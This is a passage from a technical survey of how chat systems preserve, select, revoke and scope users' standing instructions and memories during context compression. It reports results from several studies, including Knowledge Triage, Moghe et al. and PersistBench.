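| Past event | "Refactored auth module yesterday" | Reduce to a placeholder |

After compaction, a program checks that every constraint is still there. It restores any that are missing, and if there isn't enough room, it marks the result as unsafe.

On instruction files from GitHub, Knowledge Triage kept 100 percent of the constraints when it cut the text to half its length, 95 percent at a quarter and 80 percent at a tenth. The best language-model summaries kept 53, 39 and 24 percent at the same lengths. The researchers also rebuilt another system from its published description. That system scores all types of content on one scale, and it kept 99 percent of the constraints at half length but only 43 percent at a tenth, so full protection matters most when space is short.

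These percentages count only the constraints that the classifier had recognised, which Knowledge Triage keeps by design, so in practice the method is limited by how well the classifier recognises constraints. The default classifier checks whether removing an item could make some action unsafe, which helps with rules that users phrase as facts. Zerhoudi and colleagues rewrote 50 safety rules in four grammatical forms. When the rules were plain statements, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin", the default classifier recognised 90 percent of them, compared with 62 percent for the same language model with an ordinary classification prompt. The default classifier should therefore often recognise "I'm allergic to nuts" too.

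Knowledge Triage would probably fail to keep the JSON rule. Answering in prose is rarely dangerous, so the rule looks like a preference, much like the one about indentation, and the method drops preferences to make room for constraints. When compressing text to half its length, it kept 51 percent of preferences, while three crude methods, such as keeping only the first half of the text, kept between 63 and 78 percent. To protect format rules, a developer would have to widen the definition of a constraint to include any instruction that governs all later replies.

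### Rules that apply only to some subjects

A user may have many standing instructions that each cover one subject, such as "When I ask about code, give version numbers". The software can send all of them every time, or it can try to select the ones that apply.

*Interpreting User Requests in the Context of Natural Language Standing Instructions* (Moghe, Xia and colleagues, 2023) compared these options. Each of its 2,040 test cases combines a user's request with a profile of about ten standing instructions, about two of which apply. In one, the profile contains "If I'm looking for a flight, American Airlines is my go-to", and the user asks for a round trip from New York to San Francisco. The model must write the command that a booking program would need, including the airline.

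The table shows how often each method selected exactly the right instructions, and how often GPT-4 then wrote exactly the right commands.

| Instructions GPT-4 received | Right selection | Right commands |
|---|---|---|
| The whole profile | – | 42.0% |
| Selected by BM25 | 17.3% | 11.8% |
| Selected by embedding similarity | 14.6% | 25.4% |
| Selected by GPT-4 in two passes | 68.5% | 46.0% |
| The correct ones | – | 58.5% |

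BM25's result is even worse than it looks, because a method that never selected anything would get 16.7 percent of the selections right, since no instruction applies in a sixth of the cases. Exact matching is a harsh measure for both similarity methods, because they always return a fixed number of instructions while the correct number varies from none to ten. But the commands also got much worse, so the methods were leaving out instructions that GPT-4 needed.

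Sending the whole profile worked almost as well as having GPT-4 first choose which rules to send, and far better than either similarity method. For a store of ten short rules, selection is hardly worth the effort. These tests used models from 2023, and current models should handle an unfiltered list better.

Selecting rules becomes more attractive as the list grows. The retrieval step in Knowledge Triage labels each rule with the topics it covers. It retrieves every rule that shares a topic with the question, then fills the remaining places by similarity. A rule like "Answer in JSON" can be labeled with every topic, so the same step retrieves both general and specific rules.

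Zerhoudi and colleagues tested this step by mixing a retailer's policies with 1,000 unrelated documents and asking 50 questions about the policies. The first 20 results included 96 percent of the applicable rules, compared with 67 percent for embedding similarity alone. With 50 results, the figures were 100 and 91 percent. However, the researchers also used matching topics to define which rules were applicable, so the method was almost certain to find them. The test shows that correct topic labels help, but not how often a system would assign them correctly.

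A model asked to search for relevant instructions can search for the wrong thing. *Context as an Environment* (2026) describes a case in which the user had said to avoid toll roads. The model later misread a question about a trip as one about the user's preferred mapping tool. It searched for that preference several times but never for limits on the route, even though the remark about tolls had appeared in its earlier results. LIGHT's relevance filter, which decides which of its scratchpad notes reach the model, carries a similar risk.

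### When the user changes or cancels a rule

If a user who asked for JSON later writes "Use plain text from now on", an instruction store that only adds entries will contain two contradictory rules. If the user instead writes "You can stop using JSON", the result may be worse, because a detector that looks for new rules may find none and leave the JSON rule in force.

Wang and colleagues' detector adds new rules and skips duplicates but has no step for removing old ones. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that Rhea can't revoke instructions or resolve conflicts between them.

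*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) measures the harm from an outdated store. Seven models each handled five conversations in which the user cancelled or changed a constraint. The researchers then gave the models the history alone, with the old store, or with a corrected store.

| What the model received | Followed the old rule | Respected the change |
|---|---|---|
| History alone | 2.9% | 94.3% |
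| History and outdated store | 74.3% | 20.0% |
| History and corrected store | 0.0% | 97.1% |

With only 35 replies per row, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the outdated store had a very large effect. The models had access to the user's message changing the rule, but they usually followed the outdated store anyway. When the full history is available, an outdated store can be much worse than none. The researchers supplied the corrected store themselves, so the test doesn't show whether software could have made the correction.

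A store that handles changes must be able to replace and cancel entries as well as add them. *MoM* (2026) keeps old entries and marks them as superseded, so that the system can reverse a mistaken update. In its example, a client's budget rises from 30,000 dollars to 50,000, and a week later the user withdraws the higher figure as an error. The system can restore the first figure because it was never overwritten. *TokenMizer* (2026) also distinguishes decisions that the user has cancelled from those that are merely out of date. It shows the model the cancelled decisions as warnings, so that the model doesn't adopt them again, and hides the outdated ones. Both designs concern facts and decisions more than format rules, but the same labels would suit a switch from JSON to plain text and back.

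Similarity search can't tell which rule is still in force, because an old rule and its replacement are about the same thing. "Answer in JSON" and "Stop answering in JSON" would both score well against a question about format. *MemOps* (2026) notes more generally that retrieval by similarity may overlook whether a statement is still valid.

Some rules also end without a new instruction. "Do not delete any emails until I confirm" should stop applying once the user confirms, and an agent that kept obeying it could not finish the job. The store has to record the condition that ends each rule, and the software has to detect when the user meets it. Letting the user check the list is a simpler safeguard because, as Moghe and colleagues point out, people can read and edit instructions written in plain language.

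### When the store gets too long

If nothing removes old entries, the store keeps growing. At a false-alarm rate of 5.5 percent, it would gain about 14 mistaken entries over a chat with 257 user messages. The extra tokens would cost little, but models tend to follow rules less reliably when there are more of them, as happened in the SEQUOR tests with three rules instead of one.

Stored instructions can also outgrow the space reserved for them. Zerhoudi and colleagues looked at the few instruction files whose constraints and procedures barely fitted into half the file's original length. Knowledge Triage's final check marked 28 percent of the results as unsafe, and the rest kept every constraint. Without that check, the system lost an average of 57 percent of the constraints it should have kept, and gave no warning. A user who is warned can shorten the list.

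### Rules applied where they don't belong

Sending every stored item with every question can make a model use items that are irrelevant to the question. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PersistBench* with the kind of memories that chat assistants save about users. They gave 18 models a question and a list of 4 to 16 memories, some of them irrelevant to the question. In 200 "cross-domain" cases, a memory from one part of the user's life could distort an answer about another. For example, a remark about schooling could affect medical advice.

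The median failure rate in these cases was 53 percent. The researchers used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, then kept the hard ones. They also generated three replies for each case and counted the case as a failure if a language model judged any of the three to be clearly distorted. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how often ordinary replies misuse a memory.

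A rough calculation shows how much the three attempts matter. If every reply had the same chance p of failing, independently of the others, then

1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.53

and p would be about 22 percent. If some cases always fail and others never do, the rate per reply would be the full 53 percent. The true figure for a typical model is probably somewhere in between, and it applies only to these difficult cases. The models also varied widely, from 4 percent for GPT-5.2 to 91 percent for a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B.

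Most of these memories are personal facts, whereas the JSON rule should affect answers on every subject, so the results are more relevant to rules with a limited scope. Moghe and colleagues found a smaller version of the same problem with standing instructions. When none of a user's instructions applied, GPT-4 wrote the right commands in 68 percent of cases without seeing the instructions and in 57 percent when given the whole profile. When the current request contradicted a stored instruction, the request should have taken priority. GPT-4 wrote the right commands in 70 percent of these cases when given the correct selection of instructions and in 35 percent when given the whole profile.

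Even a general rule can be wrong for a particular reply. A user who wants a joke at the end of every answer may not want one in a letter to the tax office. *BenchPreS* (2026) tests whether models can apply some stored preferences and suppress others in the same situation. *PairPref* (2026) changes the circumstances while keeping the preference and the request the same, to test whether the model detects that the preference no longer fits.

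Filtering memories by similarity can prevent cross-domain failures, but it again drops memories the model needs. When Pulipaka and colleagues raised the minimum cosine similarity from 0 to 0.6, cross-domain failures fell from 50 percent to none. In a separate set of cases where the model needed a memory to answer well, failures rose from 20 to 97 percent. Having a language model choose the memories produced smaller changes in both directions, with cross-domain failures falling from 50 to 31 percent and failures to use a needed memory rising from 19 to 27 percent.
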